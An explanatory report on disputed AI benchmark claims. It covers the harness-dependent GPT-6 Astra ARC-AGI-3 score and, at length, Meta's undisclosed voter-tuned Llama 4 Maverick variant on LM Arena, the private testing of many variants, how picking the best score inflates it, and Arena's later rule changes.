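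Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026, in addition to its Open Problems benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the new benchmark consists of 68 significant problems that were still open that August. A system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Fixing the budget removes one of the main uncertainties about o3's score.

### The same dispute over GPT-6 Astra

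In 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize had tested Astra with two harnesses, another word for scaffolds. Its standard harness gives all models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

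| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A favourable set-up probably meant more computation for o3, but it doesn't have to. Astra's gain came from letting the model keep its earlier work.

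The argument was about how people used the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The Next Web admitted that it made the same mistake in its launch coverage.

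Readers had much more information than in December 2024. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day with their costs and conditions, and any developer can use the features that produced the higher score. ARC Prize will now report results from both harnesses and label each one.

Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the scaffold and the run, but the first change to Fable's score was 9.8 points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

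## Whether the Llama 4 model tested was the one released

Meta announced two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and offered both for download the same day. In the opening summary of *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credited Maverick with "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited a score of 1417 on LM Arena, which "an experimental chat version" had achieved. The score put Maverick second on the site, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

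People who tried Maverick were puzzled because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. Researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that the model on LM Arena was a separate variant, "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch was the first to report this, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta never released the variant, which was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

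### How LM Arena responded

Two days after the launch, LM Arena criticized Meta for interpreting its policy differently from how it expected developers to, and for not stating plainly that it had customized the variant to appeal to voters. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. It also promised to update its rules and test the version developers could download, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces.

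The released Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned against reading too much into this, because neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models then on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Maverick was a respectable model, but both rankings put it well below second place.

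### Why voters preferred the experimental version

Voters on LM Arena often can't quickly check whether an answer is right. Length, headings and bold text make an answer look thorough, and an enthusiastic tone is pleasant to read even when the answer is wrong.

The published battles allowed outsiders to compare the two Mavericks even after the experimental one had gone. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the same prompts to the released version and had a Google model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They also studied 10,000 battles between various models from the summer of 2024, to see which traits went with winning. Their measure amounts to the percentage of pairs that point one way minus the percentage that point the other:

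| Trait | Winning answers compared with losing ones, 2024 | Experimental Maverick compared with released Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +16 | +97 |
| More concise | −9 | −75 |
| More avoidant in tone | −7 | −7 |
| More open about its limits | −5 | −3 |

The experimental version was wordier than the released version in at least 97% of pairs and more enthusiastic almost as often. On all four traits, it differed in the direction voters reward. It was also somewhat worse at following a requested output format.

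Voters in 2024 also favoured factually correct answers, by 11 points. The figure for verbosity was higher, but that doesn't prove voters cared more about length than correctness. A trait scores low on this measure if two answers seldom differ in it, and answers probably differ in length more often than in correctness.

The experimental version used emojis freely, but they do not seem to have won it votes by themselves. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an LM Arena analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, estimated how strongly each feature of an answer predicts the vote when the others are held equal. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and practically zero (−0.004) for the number of emojis. In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but Chen and colleagues caution that cheerful answers may also be better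 ones.

LM Arena also publishes a ranking with "style control", which estimates and removes the effect of length and formatting. With style control, experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth, so length and formatting probably account for just part of the gap between it and the released version, which ranked 32nd. The rest may have come from its tone, or from answers that voters had good reason to prefer. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* looks at the battles and calls it baffling that users kept choosing verbose and often incorrect answers, but does not count how often this happened.

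Style also affected the rankings of models from developers other than Meta. When Arena introduced style control in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

### Whether Meta disclosed enough

Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the tested variant "also performs well on LMArena". Meta could also point out that it had labelled the variant and that LM Arena did not forbid customized models. The Verge agreed that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules.

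The rules help Meta less than this suggests. The March 2024 policy of LMSYS, the research group behind the site, limited the leaderboard to models "accessible to other third parties" (LMSYS, 2024). People had to be able to download the model, connect their own software to it, or use it as a public service. Nobody could download experimental Maverick. Meta offered a chatbot "built with Llama 4" in WhatsApp and its other apps, but did not identify the version. Unless that chatbot ran the experimental variant, the variant did not qualify for the leaderboard.

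LM Arena listed experimental Maverick anyway, and did not mention this rule in its rebuke. In a reply quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the site acknowledged that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before the launch. In another reply it wrote, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." That was untrue of experimental Maverick, so LM Arena shares the blame for the confusion.

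Meta's label was accurate and appeared in the announcement's opening summary, so The Verge's term "fine print" is slightly unfair. But Meta used the variant's score to advertise the performance and cost of Maverick in general. Customers usually pay for each token a model writes, so the wordier variant would have cost more per answer. Meta did not mention that the variant was unavailable, and a few lines later it invited readers to download Maverick.

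Willison reported Maverick's second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction saying he had missed the words "experimental chat version". He follows new models closely, so most other readers probably missed them too. Even someone who noticed the label could not have guessed that the released version would rank 30 places lower. Meta should have added a sentence saying that the tested version was unavailable and that the released one had no Arena score yet. TechCrunch was fair to call Meta's benchmarks "a bit misleading" in its headline, which Findeis and colleagues list among their references.

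### The separate claim about test sets

A rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions spread at the same time. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle called it "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality people saw to services that had not finished setting up the new models.

This accusation has little to do with LM Arena, where users write their own prompts, so memorizing the answers to a multiple-choice exam would not have produced Maverick's score of 1417. A charming tone would not have raised its exam results either.

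There is little public evidence on the rumour. Epoch AI's score for Maverick on the science test GPQA Diamond was only 2.8 points below the published one, but a model that had memorized the questions would do well whoever tested it. Al-Dahle was right that some early results were unreliable. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout from 36 to 43 on its index after the firm began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". But Maverick gained only one point, and the fault was in the scoring, not in how anyone had set up the model. Set-up problems also cannot explain the gap on LM Arena, because Meta had entered a different model there.

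### What Yann LeCun confirmed

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had improved its scores by not using the same model for every benchmark. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes both remarks.

LeCun's statement confirms that Meta used more than one model, as Meta's announcement had already shown, and adds a motive. It also suggests that the practice went beyond LM Arena, though he names no other benchmark in the published quotations. LeCun did not say that Meta had trained on test questions, so his statement does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

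LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team, and had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach, and considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His account is therefore probably second-hand and not entirely impartial. But he was a senior insider, and he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved as a result and sidelined the whole generative AI organization.

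### How many versions Meta tested

Experimental Maverick was one of many Llama variants on LM Arena that spring. At the end of April 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which counted the models that companies had tested there privately. The researchers disclose that Cohere competes on the site. They began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

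The researchers combined data on two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the data came from LM Arena's releases, which omit private tests. To find the private tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. When a model's answers consistently named the same company, the researchers attributed the model to that company.

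"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on Chatbot Arena in the months before Llama 4's release. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The counts are approximate because they relied on models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times.

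In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied that big companies got special treatment. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere with nine. It also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" this permission. Smaller developers who had read the existing policy may well not have known about it.

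### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose 27 variants all have a true strength of 1400, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly the error after 1,200 votes. About two-thirds of the scores will fall between 1390 and 1410. The highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, or 1420. If the developer publishes only that score, its model will seem about 20 points stronger than it is.

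The researchers tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LM Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by choosing the higher score.

The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Elsewhere they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants. LM Arena replied that these numbers depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

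LM Arena's estimate is plausible for equally good variants. If each of 50 variants gets 3,000 votes, the method in the example above gives a gain of about 14 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than chance would produce after a thousand or more votes. The variants would have to differ in actual strength, at least as voters judge it. Most of the gain would then be real. LM Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, but this argument holds only if they release that model.

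Votes cast after release correct the part of a score that came from luck. The developer chose the variant because its early voters happened to be generous, and there is no reason to expect the same of new voters. If the site pools 1,200 early votes with 1,200 new ones, the 20-point error falls to about 10, and after 10,800 new votes it falls to 2.

An advantage from tuning does not fade in this way. If a variant writes the long, cheerful answers that voters like, new voters will like them too, and more votes will only make the estimate of its advantage more precise. LM Arena therefore had to test the released version of Maverick to find out how good it was, because more votes on the experimental version would not have shown this.

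### What developers can learn from Arena data

Developers also receive the prompts that users send to their models. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from the site's battles. LM Arena complained that the paper gave open models a share of only 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The two sides were largely counting different things. The paper's current figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Another 29.7% went to models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

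Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They gave each copy the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test built from difficult Arena questions, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

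LM Arena correctly answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, not human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the Arena. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with the Arena's, but that agreement may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment did show that a developer can make a model much better at this kind of question without making it better in general. The researchers offered no evidence that Meta had trained Maverick this way.

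### Arena's current rules

Arena's rules as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants in private. Each variant has an anonymous label. Arena privately gives the developer the results once the rating has settled, and the developer may withdraw a variant before then. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. In 2025, LM Arena planned to mark scores as preliminary only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously but does not specify a number of votes.

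Arena's leaderboard includes only models that are available to the general public or that the developer has publicly promised to release within two weeks. For an unreleased model, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Meta could not have met this condition with experimental Maverick.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for two stricter measures: publishing every private score and setting a fixed limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Developers can also still tune a model for voters, as long as they release it. As recently as April 2026, Arena let them choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that can make a model chattier or more cheerful, but this option no longer appears in the October rules.
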